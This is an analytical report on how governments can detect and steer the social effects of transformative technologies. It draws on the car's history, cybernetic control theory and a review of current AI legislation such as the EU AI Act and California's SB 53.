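# Institutional Capacity for Governing Transformative Technology: Understanding, Steering and Early Warning of Social Effects

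## Transformative technology and its wider social effects

Institutional capacity for governing transformative technology is the ability of governments and other public bodies to find out how a new technology is changing society, decide what to do about it and carry out that decision. A technology is transformative when its use changes how a society works, beyond the task its makers had in mind. Carmakers, for example, sold faster travel, but within a few generations the car had also changed where Americans lived and shopped and how much oil the country needed.

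In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, of the funder Open Philanthropy, reserved the term "transformative AI" for artificial intelligence that sets off a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, found this definition and three others ambiguous and turned to economic history for help. Their historical cases all involve change that is practically irreversible, in that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources. Doing away with electricity now, for example, would probably kill a great many people, because health care and trade depend on it. The cases differ in breadth. Nuclear weapons mainly changed war and diplomacy. Electricity and the internal combustion engine are general-purpose technologies, which have many uses across the economy and effects well outside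 the industries that adopt them. The agricultural and industrial revolutions changed the basic conditions of human life, which no single later invention has done.

Irreversibility is hard to use as a test because an institution that has to act while a change is under way cannot yet know whether the change will be permanent. The looser definition is therefore more useful for governing, although it includes some technologies that never have much effect.

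Governance means all the ways a society steers conduct, including laws, regulators, public spending, courts, technical standards and the rules firms set for themselves. An institution here means a lasting organisation with staff, procedures and some authority, such as a ministry, a safety agency or a census bureau. Majone (1977), in *Technology Assessment in a Dialectic Key*, argued that institutions and technology shape each other, since institutions affect which alternatives innovators consider.

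### Direct and higher-order effects

A direct effect follows from using a technology even if people change nothing else about their lives. Higher-order effects arise when people and organisations adapt to the direct ones. For example, a new road directly shortens a commuter's drive. The commuter can then move to a bigger house farther out. Several thousand others do the same, and a supermarket opens near them. Nobody planned these later changes, and none of them looks much like an effect of the road.

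Bauer, Rosenbloom and Sharp devoted a book to higher-order effects, *Second-order consequences* (1969), a methodological essay that came out of an American Academy of Arts and Sciences committee on the space programme and society. Such effects need not be harmful or small. The freedom to choose among employers across a whole region, for example, is also a higher-order effect.

The line between direct and wider social effects is not sharp. Exhaust from one car is a direct effect, but smog forms only when a city has many cars, which happens partly because people have arranged their lives around driving.

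### The car

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress, assessed the car in *Technology Assessment of Changes in the Future Use and Characteristics* (1979). By then Americans had more than 100 million passenger vehicles, about one for every two people, and these carried over 90 per cent of personal travel. The direct benefit was this mobility, and the direct harm was nearly 48,000 deaths and 4.4 million injuries on the roads in 1977 alone.

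Cars burned 5.2 million barrels of oil a day, about 30 per cent of national demand. Engines' fuel consumption explains only part of that figure. OTA also pointed to the trillions of dollars that Americans had spent over 50 or 60 years fitting their cities, jobs and habits to the car. This adaptation also hurt public transport. As people switched from buses and trains to cars, operators cut services and raised fares, which made life harder for anyone without a car. OTA counted some 37 million adults, over a quarter of the total, in the groups most exposed to this (the old, the poor and the disabled), though many of them must have had cars.

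Retailers also moved from downtown streets to new shopping centres on the outskirts. *The Road to Autopia*, a historical essay on the car and American culture, describes how once-independent towns became parts of one metropolitan area whose residents drove to shop.

It is hard to establish how much the car contributed to the spread of the suburbs. Crime, school desegregation and white residents' reactions to the changing racial make-up of cities also drove people out of the centres, and a city may have built more roads because it was already growing outwards. *Did Highways Cause Suburbanization?* (Baum-Snow, 2007) addresses the second problem by using a national highway plan that federal officials approved in 1947. The plan was meant to link distant cities and serve defence, and the 1944 act behind it did not mention local commuting. Some cities therefore got more highways than others merely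 because they were close to other population centres. The main reason to trust the plan as a kind of natural experiment is that its routes did not track local population growth in the 1940s, whereas the roads that states actually built did.

Comparing 139 metropolitan areas on that basis, Baum-Snow estimated that each new highway through a central city cut its population by about 18 per cent. Between 1950 and 1990, the central cities lost 17 per cent of their people while metropolitan areas as a whole grew by 72 per cent. Without the interstate highways, by the same estimate, the central cities would have grown by about 8 per cent. Highways thus had a large effect, explaining roughly a third of the central cities' decline relative to their metropolitan areas.

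Ordinary city population totals did not show the decline. The population within the same cities' legal limits grew by 14 per cent, because over half of the cities annexed land as their residents moved outwards. Baum-Snow had to match printed census maps from 1950 to the census tracts of later decades to find the loss. The estimate appeared in 2007, half a century after Congress committed to paying 90 per cent of the cost of the roads.

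Motorisation in China rose by 15 per cent a year for about ten years, and the US National Academies listed much the same consequences there as in America, including congestion, air pollution and the scattering of homes and jobs. They also warned that it would be very difficult to separate the effects of motor vehicles from those of everything else that was changing in China.

Public authorities began regulating the car early, but some states took decades to follow. Connecticut passed the first state speed limit law in 1901, with limits of 12 miles an hour in cities and 15 outside them (*Setting Speed Limits*, a local history page). Drivers who met a frightened horse had to stop. As late as 1930, a dozen states had no speed limit and 28 did not require a driving licence, according to the History channel article *Connecticut enacts first speed limit law*. Every state required a licence only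 from 1954, and an examination to get one only from 1959, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Highway Statistics 2004*. The federal government held its first road safety conference in 1924 and then did little until 1966.

The table lists the main effects alongside the main American responses. The dates of the federal responses come from a list of major laws in *Characterization of the Automobile Transportation System*, a chapter of OTA's 1979 study.

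| Effect of the car | Kind | Who acted, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding and crashes | Direct | States, from 1901; Congress, from 1966, with vehicle safety standards |
| Exhaust and smog | Between the two | Congress, 1970, with emission standards for new cars |
| Decline of public transport | Higher-order | Congress, from 1964, with money for transit |
| Dependence on oil | Higher-order | Congress, 1974 and 1975, with a 55 mph limit and fuel-economy standards |
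| Spread of suburbs and shops | Higher-order | No federal regulator; local zoning; federal highway money from 1956 pushed the spread along |

Governments dealt with some of the car's wider effects as well as its direct ones. Road deaths per mile fell by about 40 per cent between 1966 and 1977, which OTA attributed partly to regulation, and Congress acted on oil within two years of the shortage of 1973–74. Apart from the speed limit, its main measure required makers' new cars to average 27.5 miles per gallon by 1985. This changed the cars but did nothing about the distances that people had arranged their lives to drive. OTA's summary volume projected that mileage would keep rising, from about 1 trillion miles in 1975 to 1.8 trillion in 2000, and that after 1985 the extra driving would cancel out further gains in efficiency. A later OTA study, *Saving Energy in U.S. Transportation*, still put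 transport as a whole, including lorries and aircraft, at over 60 per cent of American oil use.

Public policy mostly encouraged suburban growth. Governments taxed and spent to build roads, and price controls kept petrol cheap. Henry Wallace, Franklin Roosevelt's agriculture secretary, had looked forward to concrete roads and electricity drawing people out of crowded cities. By the time the problems were clear, the pattern was very hard to change. *Profile of the 80s* (1980), an American transport planning document, pointed out that over 80 per cent of the homes people would occupy in 1990 were already standing. Even a sharp rise in the cost of driving could not empty the suburban ones, and street layouts, zoning rules and lot sizes made it hard to build more densely. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology becomes harder to control as its effects become clearer.

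### Capability, deployment and social change

When would a government in 1901 have needed a forecast, and of what? That cars would work was already settled. How many people would buy one was a separate question, and what the buying would do to cities was another again. Arguments about AI often run these together. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, pull them apart into three stages:

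- A capability exists, at least inside the company that developed it.
- Firms and individuals deploy it, in widely used products and everyday work.
- Society changes measurably, in productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states.

They discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right, since they are forecasting different stages. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to use the machines, was 2116. These forecasts are now dated. Part of the 69-year gap comes from how the questions were worded, which can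 move such answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same, but wording cannot account for the whole gap.

The stages also call for different responses. Sarma and colleagues argue that safety and security measures should be tied to capability, because a dangerous capability can do harm before many people have it. Policy on jobs and schooling can wait for measured economic change, which comes later and leaves more time to adjust.

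How much time institutions will have to respond to AI before its wider social effects appear is disputed. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains lagged the first use of electricity by two to four decades. Software can be adopted without new wiring, however, and OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sufficiently capable systems might also help with their own deployment. These are good reasons to expect rapid adoption, but weaker evidence that organisations will change quickly, since a firm or a school may need years to reorganise around a tool that a person can sign up for in a minute.

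The third stage begins when change becomes measurable, so its date depends partly on who is measuring and how. American central cities, for example, were losing residents for decades while their official population totals rose.

### Why the question presses now

AI in late 2026 is moving quickly through the first two stages. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, the research group Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures of capability, mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. Deployment is easier to judge. In July, OpenAI announced that it had more than a billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026).

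The effects are also unusually wide-ranging. The first report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts, covered the economy, security, science, education, children's safety, and information and democracy. No single ministry is responsible for all of these. The panel warned that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it.

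Governments can act on the technology itself. *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (Weyl, Evans and White, 2026) describes how the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and how the company switched the models off for everyone within hours. Weyl, Evans and White, two of whom work at Microsoft, see no comparable effort to prepare society for such systems. A government in that position risks treating society as a black box, tracking which models are released and what accidents or job losses follow, with little idea of what happens in between. Can institutions detect changes like those the car brought while they are still under way, steer them, and learn of them sooner?

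## What it means to govern a system as a black box

The phrase "black box" comes from electrical engineering. An engineer gets a sealed box, applies voltages to its input terminals, reads the output terminals and tries to work out what is inside. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, turned this into a general method. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, animals and societies.

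Some of the engineers' black boxes were real devices. When a secret bomb-sight went wrong, someone had to decide without opening it whether to send it for repair or scrap it. Telephone engineers tested working equipment from outside because they did not want to take it apart without good reason. People often chose to treat a thing as a black box because opening it would have caused too much trouble.

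The investigator keeps a dated record of the box's inputs and outputs, and can learn about the box only by rearranging that record. One of Ashby's examples has two possible inputs and four possible outputs, which makes eight combinations. A record of 17 observations shows what follows seven of them. The eighth never occurred, so what follows it is unknown, however regular the other seven are. If the same combination leads to different results, the investigator can record more variables, as a chemist does when traces of chloride turn out to explain an erratic reaction. Otherwise the investigator can predict only averages.

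A government that treats society as a black box has a record of the products it licensed and the taxes it set, and of the accidents, prices and unemployment that followed. That record may be good enough to act on, but it doesn't cover combinations that have never occurred, and a transformative technology is likely to produce some.

Officials can look inside a society in ways that a sealed box would not allow. They can interview employers, link tax records or send someone to watch how an office works. Some of what they don't know would be expensive or intrusive to find out, and some of it no official has the job of finding out.

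### Which box?

In writing about AI, "black box" usually means the model itself, a neural network whose billions of parameters even its developers cannot interpret as reasons for what it does. Not knowing how a model works is a separate problem from not knowing how society works. Researchers who could explain every step by which a model drafts a contract would still not know whether law firms would respond by hiring fewer trainees, taking on more clients or cutting their fees. Conversely, a labour ministry could track trainee hiring closely without understanding the model. Engineers understood car engines very well in the decades when nobody had a good account of what cars were doing to cities.

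Ashby uses rubber to illustrate the same gap between part and whole. Chemists spent years looking for what made the rubber molecule contract, but a single molecule does not contract. Rubber shortens because its molecules jostle one another, much as the ends of a rope laid straight on a crowded beach soon move closer together. In principle, someone who knew every part and every connection could have predicted this. Nobody knows a society that completely, and knowing one part of it (the AI model) extremely well doesn't show how the parts are connected.

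Political scientists had meanwhile begun to model government as a black box. Easton (1957), in *An Approach to the Analysis of Political Systems*, proposed a general scheme in which society supplies demands and support, the political system converts them into decisions, and the decisions act back on the system. The University of Szeged's *Political system theory*, a teaching text, calls this a black-box model and defends it as a simple scheme that fits many kinds of state. Karl Deutsch's *The Nerves of Government* (1963) instead studies the channels inside government that carry information and decisions, setting aside the state's power, laws and institutions. Deutsch treats governing as a kind of steering that depends on messages getting through. Seibel (2012), in *Berechnendes Regieren*, called the book a paradigm shift in the history of modelling politics on machines, which Thomas Hobbes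 had begun three centuries earlier with clockwork and geometry.

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg complained in 1982 that economists had long treated technology as a black box, measuring its effect on output without looking at how engineers invented or improved it. When a government follows a technology closely but knows little about how people adapt to it, society is the black box and the government observes it from outside. The government is also trying to control what it observes, and cybernetics has some exact results about that kind of control.

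### How many responses a regulator needs

Regulating something, in Ashby's sense, means keeping some important quantity within acceptable limits despite disturbances. A game between two players, the disturbance and the regulator, illustrates what this requires. The disturbance picks a row of the table below, and the regulator sees the row and then picks a column. The outcome is the letter where the row and column meet, and the regulator wants an *a*.

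| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

The regulator can win every time by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. Without column γ, however, it cannot get an *a* when the disturbance is 3.

Suppose a regulator faces eight possible disturbances and has two responses, and that each response gives a different outcome for every disturbance. Any given outcome can then arise from at most two disturbances, one for each response. The eight disturbances must therefore lead to at least four different outcomes, whichever responses the regulator chooses. Four responses could reduce the number of outcomes to two, and it would take eight to reduce it to one.

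This is the law of requisite variety. In its general form it uses entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits:

H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) − H(response)

Eight equally likely disturbances have an entropy of 3 bits. A choice between two responses has at most 1 bit, so at least 2 bits of uncertainty remain in the outcome, which is the entropy of four equally likely outcomes.

Having the responses is not enough. A regulator that chose between its two by tossing a coin would gain nothing, and Ashby's fuller version of the inequality shows why:

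H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) + H(response | disturbance) − H(response)

The middle term is the uncertainty about the response that remains once the disturbance is known. If the response is chosen by coin toss, this term is 1 bit, which cancels the 1 bit subtracted at the end and returns the floor to 3 bits. Responses reduce uncertainty only to the extent that they depend on what has happened, so a regulator needs information about events as well as the means to respond.

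The regulator in the game can also see the whole table, but the table doesn't explain why disturbance 2 and response β lead to *c*. It is a black-box record with every cell filled in. A government with a complete table that stayed correct could govern by it without any theory of how society works internally.

The assumption that a response never gives the same outcome for two different disturbances is often too pessimistic for a society, which absorbs many shocks without help. Ashby allowed for cases where outcomes repeat. If each response lets up to four of the eight disturbances end in the same outcome, two responses may be enough to keep the outcome the same for all eight. Unemployment pay works a little like this, since it supports a household in much the same way whether the job was lost to automation, foreign competition or bankruptcy.

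I doubt that anyone could calculate the requisite variety of a ministry.

The number of disturbances depends on how finely the analyst divides them, and the law covers only the number of outcomes, not how bad they are. Four tolerable outcomes would be better than one disaster. The law is still a reason to distrust any plan to manage a technology's varied effects with one or two instruments, unless society will absorb most of the variety itself.

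### Must a good regulator be a model?

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) argues that regulating a system well requires modelling it. If that were right in the ordinary sense of "model", governing society as a black box would always be a mistake.

In Conant and Ashby's proof, a regulator takes an action while a system is in some state, and the outcome depends on both. The regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Suppose a regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state, and the two lead to different outcomes. It could make the outcomes more predictable by always choosing the action whose outcome is more common overall, so it is not optimal. All the actions an optimal regulator takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one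 of them. This leaves a rule that assigns one action to each state, and they call a regulator with such a rule a model. They concede that other regulators can be just as successful but consider them needlessly complicated.

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) objects that the theorem uses "model" in a very weak sense. A regulator would count as a model if it copied the system's state as its action, or if it did the same thing in every state and nothing else worked better. The proof also assumes that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly, and getting that knowledge is most of the difficulty for a government. Low entropy is also an odd standard of success, because a regulator would score perfectly if it produced the same bad outcome every time, such as a famine.

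Wentworth's repair adds conditions under which a regulator does need a model. The regulator receives information in two instalments, and must choose what to keep from the first before the second reveals which decision it faces. The possible decisions are so varied that any difference in beliefs about the system would matter to at least one of them. Under these conditions, a regulator that decides optimally and stores as little as possible must store exactly the probability of each state of the system given the first instalment, which most people would call a model.

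The repaired theorem roughly describes the position of a national statistics office, which has to collect figures before anyone knows which policy questions will come up. A speed camera only has to detect speeding, so it can discard all other information. But the theorem is about optimal decisions, which no government makes, so it doesn't prove that a government needs a model to decide adequately.

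Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, define a good regulator as anything that can keep a situation within set limits indefinitely, given a suitable start, even if it does not perform optimally. They prove that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them consistently. This is true even of a doorstop, whose one "belief", that the door is in an acceptable position and will stay in one, never changes. They therefore reject the claim that designers must always start by building a model.

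In some sense, a ministry always has a model of society. It is therefore more informative to ask how much it would change its conduct if it learned something new about what was happening than to ask whether it has a model.

### What a published total can hide

Past observations of a system may reveal the state of a part that is hidden. Ashby describes an observer who cannot see a component that affects a machine's behaviour. The observer can still predict the machine correctly by remembering earlier inputs, because the hidden component's present state depends on them. Control engineers call a system observable if measurements over time are enough to work out its internal state. Whether they are enough depends on the system as well as on how long the observer measures it.

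Take an occupation with J junior jobs and S senior ones. Junior jobs grow at a rate *a* each year and senior jobs at a rate *b*. The government knows both rates but publishes only the total number of jobs:

- This year's total = J + S
- Next year's total = (1 + *a*)J + (1 + *b*)S

The coefficients form the observability matrix, with rows (1, 1) and (1 + *a*, 1 + *b*). Its determinant is *b* − *a*. When this is not zero, two totals are enough to recover the split:

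S = (next year's total − (1 + *a*) × this year's total) ÷ (*b* − *a*)

Suppose junior jobs shrink by 10 per cent a year, senior jobs grow by 5 per cent, and the total rises from 100,000 this year to 102,000 next year. The number of senior jobs this year is then (102,000 − 90,000) ÷ 0.15, or 80,000, which leaves 20,000 junior jobs. The published total rises by 2 per cent while 2,000 junior jobs disappear, but anyone who knows both rates can work out that loss from the totals.

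If the two rates are equal, the determinant is zero and the method fails. An occupation with 20,000 juniors and one with 50,000 then produce the same totals forever, so collecting more data on the total cannot distinguish them. This doesn't matter to someone who cares only about the total, but the split matters to the juniors and to anyone who wonders where the next generation of senior staff will come from.

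Similar growth rates are nearly as bad, because published figures contain errors. If junior jobs grow by 4 per cent and senior jobs by 5 per cent, again starting from 20,000 and 80,000, the correct total for next year is 104,800. If statisticians overcount that total by 1,000, the formula gives 180,000 senior jobs in an occupation that has only 100,000 jobs. The same error in the earlier case would have shifted the answer by less than 7,000.

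Waiting longer between totals helps, because small differences in growth compound. Comparing this year's total with the one ten years later would bring the effect of the 1,000 error back down to about 7,000. But the government would have to wait ten years, and the rates would have to stay constant and known throughout. A technology that changes how firms hire will change the rates. If the government has to estimate them as well, it has four unknowns instead of two and needs at least four totals, preferably very accurate ones.

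A combined job total can hide a change in junior or senior jobs, and the easy remedy is to count the two separately. Official totals hid the decline of American central cities in a similar way. Real payroll data on AI and young workers appear later in this report.

### Where little inner knowledge is enough

A thermostat is an obvious example of governing a system from outside. Ashby's version keeps a bath of water between 36 and 37°C by measuring the temperature and switching the heater on or off. The controller needs no information about what disturbed the temperature, whether someone added cold water, opened a window or dropped in a cold object.

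This method corrects an error only after it has occurred, so it can never be perfect, as Conant and Ashby pointed out. They compare two ways a cow keeps its blood warm. A centre in its brain responds to a fall in blood temperature, so the blood has to cool first. Nerves in the skin detect cold air and start the response before the blood has cooled. A government that watches only accidents and unemployment relies on the slower method. The slower method is adequate for a bath of water because half a degree does no harm, the heater acts within minutes and always in the same direction, and the water does not change its behaviour because it is being regulated.

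An emissions tax is a harder case, because it governs people. The government charges firms for each tonne they emit. A firm that can cut emissions for less than the tax has a reason to do so, and one that cannot will pay. Officials do not need to know how a particular firm's furnaces work or what its cuts would cost, because its managers already know, and the tax gives them a reason to use that knowledge. This kind of policy deliberately treats firms as black boxes, and it can work better than detailed orders from people who only partly understand how the firms operate.

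A government that taxes emissions still has to be able to measure them, and it needs a rough idea of the damage per tonne. It also has to notice if factories move abroad, where it can't measure their emissions. If it cares about an exact quantity of emissions, it will have to adjust the tax after seeing how firms respond, so they must respond soon enough for the adjustment to be useful.

It also helps to ask for less detail. An astronomer who asked for the path of every star in a cluster of 20,000 would get volumes of numbers and probably have little use for them. Ashby noted that the astronomer usually wants to know something simpler, such as whether the cluster will contract into a ball or spread into a disc. For an economy, "It will return to its usual state" may be a sufficient answer. A finance ministry facing a new technology may likewise need to know only whether tax revenue will recover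 within a few years, which is much easier to study than the future of every occupation.

### When it is a fault

Long delays can turn a sensible correction into a harmful one. A health ministry that is short of 1,000 nurses might change its workforce each year by exactly the shortage in its latest figures. If the figures are current, the shortage disappears in a year. If they are a year old, the ministry keeps hiring after the gap has closed, and the workforce swings indefinitely between a shortage of 1,000 and a surplus of 1,000. If they are two years old, the swings grow, to a surplus of 2,000, then a shortage of 4,000, then a surplus of 7,000. The ministry could dampen the swings by correcting only half the measured gap each year, but the workforce would take many years to settle. Knowing how nurses train and why they leave would let the ministry forecast next year's shortage and act on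 that instead of on old figures.

New kinds of input cause a different problem, because the table has no entry for them. Past experience can supply one only if someone has a reason to think the new case resembles an old one, and that reason has to come from some idea of how the system works inside. A ministry that expects AI to affect clerks as earlier office software did is relying on such an idea, even if no one has written it down.

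Correction after the fact also assumes that somebody can undo the error, or at least survive it. Ashby defined a mouse's survival by listing the states in which it still counts as a living mouse. After an encounter with a cat, a mouse that has changed posture or lost an ear is still in one of those states, but a mouse in four pieces is not, and no later adjustment will restore it. Few social changes are that final, but a government that learns from mistakes still has to know beforehand which ones it could neither undo nor survive, and those won't be in the record of outputs.

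People react to those who govern them. Firms relabel jobs to avoid a tax on automation, or hire early because they expect a subsidy to end. The table then changes because the government has used it. Conant and Ashby allowed for slow change of this kind by saying that a changing system needs a changing model. That is reasonable if the regulator can update its model faster than the system changes, which is doubtful when a technology spreads in months and the main survey comes out once a year.

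None of these conditions makes black-box governance useless by itself. Delays are tolerable if the harm is small, and even an irreversible change may be harmless. Governing from outside is sensible when results appear quickly, mistakes are easy to reverse, and the future is similar enough to the past. Examining the system's inner workings then takes money and reduces privacy for little benefit. Black-box governance becomes a fault when a government relies on outputs for warnings that will come too late to use, and could have learned more at reasonable expense.

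The car was an example of both kinds of case. Crashes killed many people immediately, and the police could count the deaths, so regulators could try a safety standard and see whether deaths fell. The spread of the suburbs was slow and hard to reverse, so a government that was right to regulate brakes by results could still have been wrong to regulate land use that way. With AI, dangerous medical advice from a chatbot may be suited to regulation by results, as brakes were, while a gradual loss of the junior jobs in which people learn a profession looks more like the spread of the suburbs.

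## Does existing governance treat society this way?

Governments regulate brakes by results because that works. The complaint about powerful technology is that they do the same where results arrive too late to use. The argument has four premises:

1. Rules for powerful technology attach mainly to products, models and firms.
2. The tests and thresholds in those rules mostly stop at the edge of the technical system.
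3. The largest social effects arise from how people and institutions adapt.
4. No body has both the mandate and the means to follow those effects across sectors.

The conclusion is that governance lacks a working account of society. Anyone can use legal texts to check the claims about rules and tests, but the claims about adaptation and public bodies are harder to settle because they depend on history and on what those bodies actually do.

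### What the AI laws attach to

The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and end up inside many other products. The heaviest duties for these models apply to those with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the law with amendments up to 27 July 2026, a model is in this group if it has "high impact capabilities". Regulators presume that a model has these capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips that each perform a thousand trillion operations a second would reach that total in under twelve days.

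The Commission can also designate a model because its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria include the number of registered end-users and whether at least 10,000 businesses in the EU have registered to use the model, according to the copy of the Act kept by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. These counts measure how far a model has spread, but not what businesses did differently after registering.

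The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* lists four extra duties for companies with such models: testing the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and keeping the model and the computers it runs on secure.

California's SB 53 also applies to developers of the most advanced models. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they handle safety and, according to CalMatters, send summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois have passed broadly similar laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

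Congress is considering three major proposals, none of which is law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It provides for model cards (documents describing a model), independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that vary by the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares a revised version with the other two proposals. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.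 All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

The claim that rules attach to products, models and firms is right about laws on advanced AI. It is weaker evidence about governance as a whole than it seems, because people rarely call a law a technology law unless it is about the technology. General laws also cover some of technology's effects, so an employer who replaces clerks with software owes them the same redundancy pay as one who lays them off after losing customers. The AI Act also regulates particular uses, such as screening job applicants, and the European Commission must review the list of high-risk uses every year.

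It also makes sense to attach duties to firms, because a firm can test its model and a regulator can fine it for failing to. A regulator cannot enforce a duty on the labour market, because no single party controls it.

### Where the tests stop

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, mentions society. It covers risks that have a significant impact on the EU market because of a model's reach, or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". But the risk must also be specific to high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

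Read strictly, that condition excludes any effect that does not come from the frontier of AI, however large. If half the law firms in Europe stopped hiring trainees because a cheap, two-year-old model could draft routine contracts, that would not count as a systemic risk. A model could even drop out of the category because competitors had overtaken it, while its effect on society stayed the same.

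The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice on safety want the Commission to adopt the strict reading. In their statement, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they explain that they wrote the chapter for 5 to 15 companies and feared that hundreds of models would soon pass the compute threshold. A small office can supervise 15 companies properly, but a narrower duty leaves out more of AI's social effects.

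Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that "systemic risk" in the Act is more a stand-in for uncertainty about what these models will do than a concrete threshold for intervention. If that is right, the reference to society leaves room for regulators to act on social effects later but does not specify what to measure now.

The code of practice is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. It goes further into society than the Act's own wording. When companies list the risks of a model, they have to consider such things as public mental health, economic security, democratic processes and the concentration of power. They must always assess four risks:

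- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or of important decision-makers

For each of the four, a company has to set measurable tiers of risk, defined by what the model can do and, if the company chooses, by other measures. It also has to estimate when its models will reach a higher tier than any has so far, but not when social effects will appear. Companies may choose surveys and interviews with affected people from a list of methods. Monitoring after release must gather information on a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", and the "and/or" arguably lets a company leave out the effects.

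A company can also skip some of the work if its new model is "similarly safe" to one it has already assessed. The new model must score no higher on the relevant benchmarks, and the company must not foresee the risk playing out in a materially different way. The criteria do not include how many more people will use the new model, although a conscientious company might consider it.

Two European Parliament committees proposed that the technical standards under the Act should also take account of risks to fundamental rights, the environment and society as a whole, but negotiators rejected this. Chen and Metcalf describe the episode in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, a May 2024 policy brief from the research institute Data & Society.

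SB 53 is narrower than the code. Its definition of catastrophic risk requires death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. The harm must also come from a model doing one of four things, which the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* lists as helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, conducting a cyberattack, doing something that would be a crime if a person did it, and evading its developer's or user's control. Finally, the harm must arise from a single incident, so a thousand separate incidents that each seriously injured five people would not count.

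The AI Act's list of serious incidents is broader. It includes breaches of fundamental rights law as well as deaths and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. But an incident still has to happen at a particular time, so the gradual disappearance of trainee posts would not count as one.

The table compares these rules with Article 34 of another EU law, the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms.

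| Law or proposal | What brings it into play | What someone must assess or report | Social measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Training compute, or designation by the Commission | Systemic risks and serious incidents | User counts; harm to society named but not specified |
| EU code of practice | Same models, if the company signs | Four fixed risks, plus others the company identifies | Surveys and interviews, both optional |
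| California SB 53 | Advanced model from a large developer | Catastrophic risk | Deaths, injuries and damage in one incident |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Advanced model; duties vary with developer's size | Catastrophic risk and safety incidents | None among the main provisions |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Release of an advanced model | The model, before approval | None among the main provisions |
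| SAFE AI Act (proposed) | Development of advanced models | Models, with evaluators inside the company | None among the main provisions |
| Digital Services Act, Article 34 | 45 million monthly users in the EU | Effects on rights, elections, health and minors | Required, but the platform chooses how |

Researchers' tests have had the same bias. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Laura Weidinger and colleagues sorted safety tests into three layers. For false information, a capability test would check how often a model gets facts wrong, a human interaction test would check whether people believe the errors, and a systemic impact test would look at what happens to public trust in information. The great majority of the tests they found were capability tests, and very few concerned systemic impact.

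That count is three years old and predates most of the models now in use. It also exaggerates the neglect, because a lab can run a hundred capability tests in an afternoon, while one good study of trust may take years. Still, the AI laws and bills do little to correct this neglect. Apart from the code of practice, they deal mainly with the AI system itself, or extend beyond it only to count users and people killed or injured.

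### How much depends on adaptation

Chen and Metcalf object to separating the technical system from society. They take the word "sociotechnical" from researchers at the Tavistock Institute. After the Second World War, a British mine owner asked these researchers why new coal-cutting machinery was not raising output as expected. The miners had worked in small, stable teams, paid by the weight of coal they cut. The machines needed many men at once and pooled everyone's output, so the teams lost their rivalry and their pride in the work, and the men slowed down, a problem that inspecting the machinery alone would not have revealed.

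A more recent case is Sepsis Watch, a machine learning system that helps staff at Duke University Hospital spot sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its designers had thought carefully about doctors, but nurses and technicians did most of the work of dealing with the system and explaining its output, and the hospital had to change its routines and hierarchies around them. The system was effective partly because staff kept repairing the disruption it caused, which no test of the model would have shown.

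Adaptation can also defeat a technology's purpose. In 2016 Congress required home health aides paid through Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to log their visits and locations in an app. Lawmakers wanted to reduce fraud, and vendors promised efficiency. But much of an aide's work cannot be split into separate tasks for an app to record. Many aides felt watched or even treated like criminals, and according to Chen and Metcalf, care got worse.

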